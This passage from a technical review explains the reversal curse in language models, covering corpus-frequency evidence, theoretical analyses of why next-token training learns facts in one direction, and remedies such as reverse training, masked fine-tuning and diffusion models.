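Allen-Zhu and Li followed all of training, but they used artificial data. Grosse and colleagues used real text but could only estimate small changes at the end of training. The natural next step is to take a model whose pretraining text is public, count how often each fact appears in each order, and compare the counts with the model's answers.

In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) come closest to this, although they counted how often names occur, not the order in which they occur. They used OLMo 2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, and indexed 11 terabytes of its open training corpus, Dolma. They took four symmetric relations (marriage, siblings, twin towns and shared borders) from a collection of Wikidata facts. They then asked yes-or-no questions in both directions, such as "Does Diego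 Maradona have a sibling named Raul Maradona?" and the same with the names swapped. The 13-billion-parameter model recognised Raul as Diego's sibling but not Diego as Raul's.

The table shows the percentage of true facts that the 32-billion-parameter model accepted when one name occurred at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other was rarer.

| Relation | Occurrences of the rarer name | Frequent name first | Rarer name first |
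|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Up to 1,000 | 70.9 | 45.0 |
| Spouse | 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| Spouse | 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2 | 66.2 |
| Sibling | Up to 1,000 | 78.6 | 67.5 |
| Sibling | 1,000 to 10,000 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| Sibling | 10,000 to 100,000 | 84.3 | 83.6 |

These are facts that Wikidata lists with the frequent name first. For a separate set listed with the frequent name second, the model still did better when the frequent name came first, so the order in the database doesn't explain the difference. The gap disappeared for all four relations when both names occurred more than 100,000 times, and for shared borders it was small throughout. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 showed similar patterns, although nobody outside Meta and Alibaba knows how much of Dolma those models were trained on.

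He and colleagues suggest that the order of names in the training text causes this. Writers tend to make the well-known person the subject of a sentence, and the subject usually comes first. A rare name would then mostly follow the famous one, while two famous names would appear in both orders often enough for the model to learn both directions. This explanation fits the figures well but remains a conjecture.

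Another, simpler possible explanation is that the model says yes more readily when a question opens with a familiar name. Every fact in these scores was true, so this bias would produce much the same gap. The test also measured recognition rather than recall, and its scoring was lenient, since one yes among up to 36 combinations of alternative names counted as recognising the fact.

If the conjecture is right, more training text will not remove the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that it persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. The Dolma counts fit this pattern, with about two-thirds of the English-named entities occurring fewer than 1,000 times and only about 5% occurring more than 100,000 times. A fact that few people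 write about is more likely to appear in only one order.

Even a count of which name comes first would show only a correlation, because facts that appear in both orders also tend to be better known. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method that could separate the effect of order from the effect of how well known a fact is. Researchers find the pretraining documents that match a test item, edit them, repeat that part of pretraining and measure what changes. The study applies this method only to whether names occur together. To test order, researchers could rewrite the documents that mention both Maradonas so that Raul comes first, then check whether the model now does better when the question starts with him.

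## Why next-word training stores a fact in one direction

A toy model with four tokens is enough to reproduce the reversal curse. Two of the tokens are names, a1 and a2, and two are descriptions, b1 and b2. The model's only weights are a table of scores, where W[x, y] is the score for y coming right after x. To get probabilities from a row of the table, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row:

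p(y | x) = exp W[x, y] / Σᵥ exp W[x, v].

The training data consists of two facts, "a1 b1" and "a2 b2". All scores start at zero, so the untrained model gives every token a probability of 1/4, whatever came before it.

### A single training step

For the pair (a1, b1), the loss is

−log p(b1 | a1) = −W[a1, b1] + log Σᵥ exp W[a1, v].

Every score in this expression comes from row a1, so the loss has a slope of zero with respect to the rest of the table. Within row a1, the slope is p(b1 | a1) − 1 for b1 and p(y | a1) for any other token y. Training moves each score against its slope, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

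W[a1, b1] rises by η · (1 − p(b1 | a1)),

W[a1, y] falls by η · p(y | a1) for every other y.

With η = 1, this is the table after one step:

| Token before | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of b1 after a1 has risen from 25% to about 48%, and further steps take it towards 100%. Training on "a2 b2" raises the probability of b2 after a2 in the same way. Row b1 never changes, because nothing in the training data comes after b1. The model therefore gives a1 and a2 equal odds after b1, however long training lasts. If the scores had started at random values, those odds would stay where they started.

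Bayes' rule gives a very different answer. Suppose the two names are equally common, b1 always follows a1, and b1 never follows a2. Then someone who sees b1 should conclude that the name was a1:

P(a1 | b1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Two tables with the same a1 and a2 rows have the same training loss whatever row b1 contains, so the loss does not favor the table that agrees with Bayes' rule.

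Strictly speaking, the model hasn't broken the rule either, because row b1 covers which token comes after b1 in a text, while the calculation is about which name came before it. A reverse question involves both, because the model has to identify the name that came before the description but write it after the description. Someone with access to the table could still find the answer by trying a1 and a2 in turn and checking which leads to b1, but the model uses only the row for the current token.

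### When all tokens share the same weights

A real language model represents tokens as vectors, called embeddings, and runs all of them through the same weights instead of keeping a separate row for each token. A training step on "a1 b1" could therefore change what the model predicts after b1. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out how large this change is in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*.

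Their first model computes the score for y after x as xᵀΘy, where x and y are the tokens' embeddings and Θ is a square matrix of weights. A training step on the pair (x, y) adds η x(y − v̄)ᵀ to Θ, where v̄ is the average embedding, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently assigns. The two scores then change as follows:

- the forward score, for y after x, by η (x·x)((y − v̄)·y);
- the reverse score, for x after y, by η (y·x)((y − v̄)·x).

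If x and y are at right angles, y·x is zero and the reverse score doesn't change. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so with 1,000 dimensions the reverse score typically changes by about a thousandth as much as the forward score. The toy model's table is the special case in which every token has its own dimension.

In the training data for this model, every pair but one appears in both orders, so there is plenty of evidence that the pairs are reversible. The last pair appears only as (x₁, y₁), and the test is whether the model gives x₁ after y₁. Writing L for the training loss and L_rev for the loss on this test, Zhu, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at every time t,

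L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε.

Here ε can be arbitrarily close to zero if the embeddings have enough dimensions. With ε = 0.01, for example, the training loss could fall to a thousandth of its starting value and the reverse loss would still be at least 93% of its own starting value. A companion theorem shows that the training loss can fall arbitrarily low while the probability of the right reverse answer stays at most 2/m, or twice the rate of random guessing, where m is the number of tokens.

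Their main theorem concerns a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, cut down to a single layer. The sentences have three tokens, "A → B" or "B ← A", where the arrows stand for a relation and its inverse, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of". Some pairs appear in both forms and others in only one. By regrouping the weights, the researchers obtain a table Y of effective weights, in which Y[x, y] is again the score for y when x is the first token. Training on "A → B" raises Y[A, B] and leaves Y[B, A] at zero. After enough steps t, a sentence from the training data satisfies

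p(B | A →) ≥ 1 − (M − 1)(Mηt/N)^(−c),

which approaches 1 as training continues, while its unseen reversal satisfies

p(A | B ←) ≤ 1/M.

M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, N the number of training sentences, η the learning rate and c a positive constant. The model becomes nearly certain of the answer in the trained direction but does no better than random guessing in the reverse direction.

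This proof depends on a simplification that makes the result less surprising. The model's last position, which holds the arrow, doesn't attend to itself, so the formula for the next token depends only on the first token. A model of this kind could not learn that "←" undoes "→", however many pairs it saw in both forms. The theorem shows that the forward step doesn't automatically produce the reversal, but it leaves open whether a model that does use the relation would learn to reverse it as a rule.

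The experiments address this better because they use full transformers with the GPT-2 design. Zhu, Huang and colleagues trained a 24-layer model for 3,000 passes through 340 sentences, which gave 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly. For the 60 unseen reversals, the probability of the right answer stayed at its starting level or fell. They also gave the model one entity as its only input and measured the score of each other entity as the next output. Scores were large for every direction that had appeared in training and near zero for the missing ones. The result held with 12 and 48 layers, vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, and entities up to three tokens long, although the theorem covers only entities of one token.

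A model may not be able to work out the rule from only 140 examples. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) used a much larger set of artificial facts, built from 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The 39,800 training sentences left out only the reversals of 200 facts. A transformer trained from scratch to predict the next token still scored near zero on those 200 reversals. It had seen every relation reversed many hundreds of times, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation for the failure.

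A symmetric loss would teach a model "B A" whenever it learned "A B". Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that such a loss would push a model that reads "John is tall" towards writing "tall is John". The alternative is to restrict the weights so that training on a fact in one direction also raises the score of the correct reverse statement, but someone would have to write such a restriction for each of a vast number of relations.

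The same analysis covers facts that a model must chain together. If training includes "A → B" and "B → C" in separate sentences, the one-layer model learns both but gives C a probability of at most 1/M when asked to go straight from A to C. Writing down B first solves the problem, since each step then follows a direction that the model has learned. Writing out intermediate steps should help less with a reverse question, because the model has no trained step from the description to the name. It would have to come up with candidate names some other way and test them in the forward direction.

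### The identity bridge

The proofs so far treat each score as nearly independent of the others. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, study a one-layer model in which the scores depend on each other much more, and reach a more hopeful conclusion. (Hanlin Zhu is an author of both papers.)

Their running example is a set of couples, with "Alice's husband is Bob" as the forward fact and "Bob's wife is Alice" as the reversal. The model takes a person and a relation and outputs a person. Its weights form a value matrix, W_OV, which the researchers write as the product of two smaller trained pieces, as in a real transformer. Apart from the part that handles relations, the matrix has four blocks:

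| | Input is a wife | Input is a husband |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is a wife** | Identity (Alice to Alice) | Reverse (Bob to Alice) |
| **Output is a husband** | Forward (Alice to Bob) | Identity (Bob to Bob) |

Many matrices fit the training data, so what the model learns depends on which one gradient descent settles on. Ma and colleagues build on an earlier result that, for this kind of model, gradient descent settles on the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few patterns can account for all the entries.

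Theorem 3.3 covers training on forward facts alone. In the resulting matrix, the reverse block is zero. The margin, which is the score of the right wife minus the score of a wrong one, is therefore

h = 0

for every wrong wife. Asked for Bob's wife, the model rates all the wives equally, just as the toy model did with a1 and a2.

The remedy is to add sentences that map each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Ma and colleagues call these the identity bridge. The sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but by Theorem 3.4, adding them makes the correct answer's margin over every wrong answer positive.

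The entries for a single couple show why this happens. Call them f (Alice to Alice), g (Bob to Alice), l (Alice to Bob) and m (Bob to Bob). The nuclear norm of this two-by-two matrix is

√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|),

and the proof minimises a sum made up largely of terms like it. Forward training requires l to be at least 1 and leaves the other entries free. With f and m at zero, the norm is 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g is zero. The identity sentences require f and m to be at least 1 as well. With all three at 1, the norm is about 2.24 if g is zero and exactly 2 if g is 1, so the cheapest matrix now includes a link from Bob to Alice that no training sentence asked for.

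Informally, once Alice has to lead to both Alice and Bob, and Bob has to lead to Bob, the simplest arrangement is for each name to lead to both. The relation then determines which one the model gives.

The toy table has no such pressure towards simple patterns. If we added "b1 b1" to its training data, the training step would raise b1's score in row b1 and lower all the others equally, so a1 and a2 would remain tied. The theorems in the two papers don't contradict each other because they concern different models, and only the model with the factored matrix benefits from the extra sentences.

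Ma and colleagues make some strong assumptions to reach this result. The model has one layer, each person is a single token with their own dimension, and attention is fixed so that the person and the relation count equally. They also set the embedding of the reverse relation to minus that of the forward relation, on the grounds that pretraining tends to give opposite relations opposite directions. The result depends heavily on this last assumption. If the embedding of "wife" were instead a new dimension that training had not affected, the model would treat "Bob's wife" like "Bob's name" and answer "Bob".

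Their experiment on a real model ran into much this problem. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on 100 couples made by randomly pairing real first names. With plain identity sentences it never learned the reversals, and for about 60% of the husbands it answered "The wife of Bob is?" with "Bob". What worked was to phrase the data like this:

- "The name of Alice's husband is?", answered by "Bob" and repeated six times;
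- "The wife of Alice's husband is?", answered by "Alice";
- "The name of Bob is?", answered by "Bob".

In this form, "Alice's husband" and "Bob" share a name, and "Alice's husband" has a known wife. The model has to infer that Bob has the same wife. Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, this is the same problem as the original one with identity sentences. They compare it to learning that one man lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then inferring that another man who lives in Japan also speaks Japanese.

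Accuracy on reverse questions rose from zero to nearly 50% for husbands and wives, and also for a similar set of parents and children. Guessing among the 100 wives would give 1%. Ma and colleagues give 40% rather than nearly 50% in the abstract on the website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The method is fragile, though. Accuracy was close to 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. Many full names are longer than three tokens, so accuracy on a name like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could well be near zero. The theory doesn't cover longer names, because it represents each person as a single token.

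Even so, the result is a counterexample to Allen-Zhu and Li's blanket claim about inverse search, because the model is an ordinary autoregressive one trained with an ordinary loss, and no training sentence puts a wife's name after her husband's. Next-token training leaves the reverse link undetermined rather than ruling it out. Whether the model learns the link depends on the rest of the data and on which solution gradient descent tends to find. When a text states a fact in only one order, the model still usually doesn't learn the reverse link, because people have little reason to write that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice.

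### Any order the model didn't train on

Reversal may be one case of something broader. The probability of a two-token text can be split up in two ways:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂).

The two products are equal by the chain rule of probability, but autoregressive training works only on the first. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, generalise this to longer texts. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders of prediction, which for ten tokens is more than 3.6 million. Let σ₀ be the order used in training. By their definition, a model suffers from the factorization curse if, for some other order σ,

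∏ₜ p(x_σ(t) | x_σ(<t)) ≠ ∏ₜ p(x_σ₀(t) | x_σ₀(<t)).

Here x_σ(<t) stands for the tokens before position t in the order σ. Taken literally, the definition covers almost every trained model, since two long products of estimated probabilities will almost never match exactly. It is more useful as a matter of degree, because a model may predict very well in its training order and poorly in another. The definition makes no assumption about the number of layers or the length of names.

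This account predicts that also training on every text backwards, token by token, shouldn't help with the reversal curse when names have several tokens. To answer a reverse question about Tom Cruise's mother, the model has to produce the name that came first, "Tom Cruise", with its tokens in the usual order. Strict backwards training gives it no practice at that.

Kitouni and colleagues tested this and compared it with two kinds of masked training, in which the model fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. One kind hides a fixed share of the tokens, and the other varies the share at random between none and all of them. These are the percentages of exact answers, with forward questions before the slash and reverse questions after it:

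| Task | Next token | Next token, plus backwards text | Masking, fixed share | Masking, varied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented key-value pairs | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 21 / 22 | 100 / 100 |
| Invented biographies | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 8 / not given | 100 / 68 |
| Wikipedia facts | 14 / 4.3 | not given | 3.4 / 2.7 | 11 / 7.9 |

Training on backwards text didn't help at all, as predicted. Reversing the order of whole entities, while keeping the tokens within each one in order, solved the first task. The failure of fixed-share masking is more surprising, because a model trained that way can use the text on both sides of a gap. Kitouni and colleagues explain that if a name has more tokens than the model usually has to fill in, part of the name is always visible, so the model is never trained to produce the whole name from the description alone. Masking a fixed share also prepares the model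 poorly for writing answers of varying length.

The remedy has a much weaker effect on natural text, as the Wikipedia row shows. For models with 100 million weights trained from scratch, varied masking raised accuracy on reverse questions but lowered it on forward ones. Mistral 7B, a pretrained model fine-tuned on the same articles, answered 21% of forward questions and 5.2% of reverse ones correctly. Its reverse score was about the same when fine-tuning began, so it probably learned those answers in pretraining.

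Coda-Forno and colleagues later identified which part of masked training makes reverse recall possible. They call the entity that comes first in the forward fact the source, and it is the answer to the reverse question. When they masked the rest of the fact but never the source, so that the model never had to predict it, reverse accuracy dropped to zero on all three datasets where they could run the test. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, a model trained with masking alone had reached 86.4%. Seeing the text on both sides is therefore not enough. For models that attend in both directions, masking only the source wasn't reliably enough either, and the only version that worked consistently masked both the source and the target.

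The identity bridge partly fits this finding. Its sentences make the model predict Alice, which ordinary forward facts don't. But the model never predicts her from Bob's name during training, so direct practice at the reverse question can't be necessary. Some model designs also transfer more from one direction to the other. Jeon and colleagues prove that in masked diffusion models, which write by filling in hidden tokens, a forward training step also lowers the reverse loss through shared weights.

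Kitouni and colleagues also checked for over-reversal, such as taking "Alice likes Bob" to mean that Bob likes Alice. They used chains of three entities, A to B to C, and asked what comes after B and what comes before it. When they added entity-reversed text without marking it as reversed, the model confused A and C in 44% of cases. With markers around the reversed text, or with varied masking, it made no such mistakes.

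Their last experiment tests whether a model can look ahead, not whether it can recall stored facts. The model is given a set of paths that start from one point, along with the end of one of them, and has to write out the path to that end. Only the first step is hard, since each later step follows from the one before. Training supplies the correct previous steps, so a next-token model can do well on most of the path without learning to look ahead. Next-token training scored 50%, the same as choosing the first step at random. Adding backwards text gave 49%, and varied masking gave 100%.

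## Changes to training and data that restore the reverse direction

Models may fail reverse questions because next-token training never makes them produce A after B. If so, training them to produce A after B should fix the problem. Researchers have tried this by changing the training text, the training objective and the design of the model, and each attempt also tests the explanation.

### Reversing the text

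The most direct change is to turn the text around. Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every document twice, once as written and once with its pieces in the opposite order. One of their examples, slightly shortened, is "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer". These are three of the ways they reverse it:

| Method | Reversed text |
|---|---|
| Word by word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to York New Syracuse in born was Cruise |
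| Names kept intact | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise |
| Random segments | York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / in Syracuse, New / born / Cruise was |

The model still reads all of these from left to right and predicts the next token, so it now has to predict "Cruise" after reading his mother's name. Keeping names intact requires a separate program to detect them. The random method doesn't need one. It cuts the text into segments of up to k tokens, puts a marker between them, and makes new cuts each time the text appears in training. Reversed text looks so unlike English that the model can easily distinguish which of the two it is generating, and Golovneva and colleagues compare it to a second language.

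A test with made-up names shows why the size of the reversed pieces matters. The training text contained every forward pair and half of the reversals, and the model had to produce the rest. Ordinary training scored 0%. Word-by-word reversal scored 95.8% on two-word names, 16.9% on three-word names and 2.0% on five-word names. Reversal that kept names intact scored 100% at every length. Word-by-word reversal scrambles the names, the same problem that Kitouni and colleagues had found with strictly backwards text.

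The method also worked on the 100,000 invented biographies on which every model trained by Allen-Zhu and Li had failed. When given all six attributes, models also trained on the reversed text produced the full name 99.0% of the time if the reversal kept names intact and 99.8% if it used random segments, up from zero. When given only the birth date, they still scored about zero. The name comes after all the attributes in a reversed biography, so the model seems to link it to the whole set and not to each attribute.

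The model that gave 99.0% of the full names gave only 0.3% of the last names when asked for the last name alone. It apparently has to write the first name before it can give the last. Anyone who asked only for the last name would wrongly conclude that the model didn't know who the person was.

For a more realistic test, Golovneva and colleagues pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text. The reverse-trained models processed one trillion tokens both as written and reversed. One ordinary model processed the same trillion tokens once (the data-matched comparison), and another processed two trillion different tokens (the compute-matched comparison). The researchers asked the models about celebrities and their parents, and counted a question as answered if any of ten attempts contained the right name. Results are percentages of questions answered.

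| Pretraining | Parent given, celebrity asked | Celebrity given, parent asked | Average on standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, compute-matched | 3.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary, data-matched | 3.2 | 2.7 | 47.5 |
| Reversed, some names intact | 10.4 | 3.8 | 47.6 |
| Reversed, random segments | 6.6 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

"Some names intact" means that names were kept intact in 5% of the reversed text, because detecting names in all of it would have taken too much computation. The other 95% was reversed word by word.

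Accuracy on the harder-looking question more than doubled, but the ordinary models had no gap between the two directions to close, so this doesn't quite count as curing a reversal curse. The gap was missing presumably because such small models know few of these facts in either direction, and a celebrity's name is easier to guess in ten tries than a parent's. If a developer has run out of text, the reversed copies provide extra practice and the benchmark average rises slightly. If computing power is the limit, the copies replace new text and the average falls by 0.6 to 1.8 points.

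Fine-tuning on facts about the invented people from Berglund and colleagues gave a much clearer result. On reverse questions that asked for a name, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 rose from 0% to 89.7% when the reversal kept names intact and to 99.0% when it used random segments. On questions that asked for a description, only random segments helped (70.0%, against 6.0% with names intact), because keeping only names intact scrambles the words of the description. Adding reversed text in pretraining gave no advantage over the compute-matched model on these questions. Reversed text therefore supplies the missing direction for the facts it contains, but there is little sign that the model learns to reverse facts in general.

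### Phrases that lead back to an earlier line

In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues asked GPT-4 which line of the American national anthem comes before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", and it gave the line before the correct one. *RECALL* (2025) uses the same line as its example of the reversal curse, but argues that the curse isn't always an obstacle in practice, because some texts already contain "self-referencing causal cycles". In these cycles, certain sequences, called cycle tokens, connect different parts of the training data and let a model get from later tokens to earlier ones.

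A song with a refrain shows how this could work. Suppose the lyrics run refrain, line A, line B, refrain. A model that has learned them in order can get from line B to the earlier line A by only moving forward, first to the refrain that follows line B and then to line A, which follows the refrain. GPT-4 used verse numbers in a similar way when it recited the Bible verse before a given one.

Going through the refrain isn't enough if it comes before four different verses, because the model also needs some way to choose among them. A fact that appears once, in one sentence, has no repeated text to lead the model back to its beginning. Cycles may explain why a model can work backwards through some well-known texts, but they offer little help with the Daphne Barrington example.

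### Filling in gaps

In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the training text in its original order and changed the objective instead. They used GLM, a family of models that can train on either next-token prediction or blank infilling. In blank infilling, the training program removes a stretch of text, and the model writes it from left to right while attending to the text on both sides of the gap.

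They fine-tuned GLM and Llama on Berglund and colleagues' invented people and tested the name-first facts. The scores are percentages of exact answers.

| Model | Objective | Forward | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next token | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Blank infilling | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next token | 72.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Blank infilling | 63.3 | 74.0 |
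| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next token | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | Next token | 58.7 | 0.0 |

Reverse scores can exceed forward ones because names are easier to reproduce exactly than descriptions. The comparison within GLM is the most useful because the model and the facts stay the same. Changing the fine-tuning objective moves the reverse score between 0% and 88%. GLM was pretrained with blank infilling but still failed in reverse when fine-tuned with next-token prediction, so the reverse score depended on the objective in use when the model learned the fact.

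Llama doesn't support blank infilling, since it can attend only to earlier positions. Simply removing that restriction causes trouble because of how Llama represents position. Its method, called rotary position embedding or RoPE, rotates the vectors that determine attention, so that the attention score between two tokens depends on their distance apart. For a token at position m attending to one at position n, the score is

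qᵀ R(n − m) k,

where q and k are vectors computed from the two tokens and R is the rotation. In ordinary training n is never greater than m, so the model has no experience of positive distances. Lv and colleagues' method, BICO, replaces R(n − m) with R(m − n) whenever n is greater than m. A word five places ahead is then treated like a word five places behind, which is a distance Llama knows.

BICO uses this two-way attention only while fine-tuning the model to fill in gaps. When the model answers questions, it again attends only to earlier tokens and writes from left to right. Lv and colleagues report a gain of about 70 percentage points on reverse questions that ask for a name. A model can therefore answer reverse questions with ordinary one-way attention if it was trained with two-way attention.

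### Masked fine-tuning

It turns out that even the two-way attention is unnecessary. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, keep the model and the next-token objective as they are and turn each document into an exercise:

1. They replace a random share of its tokens, between 5% and 95%, with a marker that means "missing".
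2. They put this damaged copy in the prompt, with an instruction to recover the original.
3. They train the model to write out the full original text.

If the damaged copy hides "Daphne Barrington" but shows the title of her film, an autoregressive model has to write her name with the title already in its context. This trains the model to go from title to name, as a reverse question requires, without disturbing the grammar of the sentence.

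Pan and colleagues tested this on the invented people, 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about events of 2025, which the models' original training data could have covered little. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and the diffusion model LLaDA. The forward score is before the slash and the reverse score is after it. Each score is the percentage of the right answer's words that appear in the reply.

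| Fine-tuning | Invented people, name first | Invented biographies | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.4 / 0.0 | 12.1 / 0.2 | 37.7 / 28.2 |
| Ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | 91.0 / 0.4 | 96.2 / 0.1 | 68.5 / 39.6 |
| Reverse training | 63.7 / 12.5 | 18.0 / 1.1 | 60.9 / 42.5 |
| Masked | 65.8 / 94.9 | 97.1 / 59.8 | 98.0 / 93.0 |
| LLaDA, no paraphrases | 87.3 / 91.3 | 89.2 / 69.6 | 90.8 / 77.8 |

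For the invented people, paraphrases in the original order taught the model to answer forward questions but did almost nothing for reverse questions. On the Wikipedia articles, paraphrases that reordered the information raised the reverse score to 62.8%, compared with 39.6% for the same number of paraphrases in the original order. The forward score barely changed. This is evidence that order matters in natural prose about real events as well as in artificial sentences.

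Reverse training did much worse in Pan and colleagues' experiments than in Golovneva and colleagues' own. The results are hard to compare because the models and scoring differ. But Pan and colleagues seem to have used reverse training without paraphrases, and its forward scores were also low, so the model may not have learned many of the facts well enough to recall them in either direction.

Two checks support the view that masking causes the improvement. Replacing the masked copy with random tokens lowered accuracy to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so a varied prompt isn't enough. When the copy was left unmasked, the method failed completely, because the model could copy the text and had nothing to learn. Masking a fixed half or three-quarters of the tokens worked about as well as varying the share. Kitouni and colleagues found that fixed-share masking failed, but their key-value and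 biography models didn't start from a chat model that could already follow an instruction to restore a text.

The scores are somewhat inflated because the team picked the point in each training run with the best test accuracy, but it did this for every method and the differences are large. Masked fine-tuning takes about twice the computation per training step, because each example contains the document twice, and about a third more memory. On the Wikipedia articles, it reached the highest accuracy of the five methods but had the lowest convergence rate, according to the rates Pan and colleagues fitted. Those rates don't support their claim that the method converges more than twice as fast as the others, which they argue makes up for the extra computation and memory.

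### Diffusion models

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion weights, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. LLaDA did well in both directions without any special fine-tuning.

For each training text, the program draws a number t between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The model then predicts all the hidden tokens at once from the visible ones, which may be on either side. With x₀ for the original text and x_t for the damaged one, the loss is

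L(θ) = −E[ (1/t) Σᵢ 1[token i is hidden] log p(x₀ⁱ | x_t) ].

The sum includes only the hidden tokens, and the factor 1/t keeps texts with few hidden tokens from counting for too little. To answer a question, LLaDA starts from a reply made entirely of hidden tokens and predicts all of them. It then hides the lowest-confidence predictions and predicts those tokens again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

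Nie and colleagues tested reversal with 496 pairs of consecutive lines from poems, giving a model one line and asking for the next or the previous one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 82.7% of the next lines right and 34.3% of the previous ones, while LLaDA got 48.8% and 42.4%. The gap between directions was 48 points for GPT-4o and six for LLaDA. That difference is more telling than LLaDA's eight-point lead on previous lines, the result that attracted attention, because GPT-4o had clearly memorized far more of the poems. Even so, the two models are very different and had different training data.

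Jeon and colleagues ran a more controlled test by fine-tuning several models on the same facts in one direction. On facts consisting of an entity, a relation and a description, LLaDA scored 92.3% forward and 81.5% in reverse. Another diffusion model, Dream, scored 83.0% and 35.0%. Three autoregressive models, from the Llama and Qwen families, scored at least 87% forward and less than 3% in reverse. One of them was Qwen 3.5, a reasoning model, although a limit of 32 tokens per reply left it hardly any room to reason. Dream may do worse than LLaDA because its developers started from an autoregressive model, but the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

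### Why seeing both sides is not enough

The usual explanation for these results is that a diffusion model uses the text on both sides of each gap, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this leaves out a step. Training on "A is B" with A hidden teaches the model to recover A when B is to the right of the gap, whereas in the reverse question "B is ___", B is to the left. Nothing in the training objective requires a model that has learned the first task to do well on the second.

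They find the missing step in how a transformer separates position from content. In their one-layer model, the score for A at a gap in position i gets a contribution from token B at position j equal to

α(i, j) · Y[B, A].

Here Y[B, A] is how strongly seeing B supports the answer A, and α(i, j) is the attention weight from the gap to B. With RoPE and similar methods, position affects only α, so Y[B, A] is the same wherever B appears.

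In the one-layer autoregressive model of Zhu, Huang and colleagues, this same entry stayed at zero. In the masked model, the forward sentence with A hidden raises it directly. If the gap in a reverse question also pays attention to B, the model can then use what it has learned. Jeon and colleagues express this by comparing two gradients over the row of weights for B, one for the forward loss and one for the reverse loss. Their inner product is

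α_fwd · α_rev · (p_fwd − e_A) · (p_rev − e_A) > 0,

where p_fwd and p_rev are the model's predicted probabilities in the two cases, and e_A puts all the probability on A. Each bracket is negative for A and positive for every other token, so multiplying them entry by entry and adding up must give a positive number. A small step that improves the forward answer by changing these weights therefore improves the reverse answer too. How much it helps depends on the two attention weights, and if the model ignored B when it came before the gap, the link would be useless.

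This account makes a prediction that goes beyond the usual explanation. If the way a model represents position matters, then changing it should change reverse accuracy, even though the model still sees both sides of every gap. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, then asked for the lowercase letter with the capital placed first:

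| How the model represents position | Forward (%) | Reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions, mixed into the content | 98.3 | 11.5 |
| RoPE | 99.3 | 43.1 |
| ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance | 99.7 | 99.8 |

An autoregressive model of the same depth scored 99.8% forward and 0% in reverse. All three masked models had the same data and objective, so their spread from 11.5% to 99.8% is strong evidence that reverse recall depends on more than seeing both sides. It also suggests why BICO works as well as it does, though Lv and colleagues don't argue this. BICO treats a word ahead like a word behind, so B's position during training resembles its position in the reverse question.

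High reverse accuracy on this task isn't always good, because a model that treats both orders alike may be prone to reversing statements that don't hold in reverse. The theory doesn't cover how a model learns that "parent of" becomes "child of", or when it shouldn't reverse a statement. The proofs also cover only one layer. In LLaDA itself, Jeon and colleagues could check only for the effects they expected, which they found. As they fine-tuned the model on forward facts, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but remained below that of the forward answer.

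Diffusion models can need more computation than autoregressive ones. An autoregressive model can save its intermediate results for the text it has already written, whereas LLaDA has to recompute them at each step. Earlier work also estimated that masked diffusion needs 16 times as much computation to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues respond that how well a model predicts text is an indirect measure of its usefulness, and that LLaDA performed about as well overall as autoregressive models they had trained on the same data.

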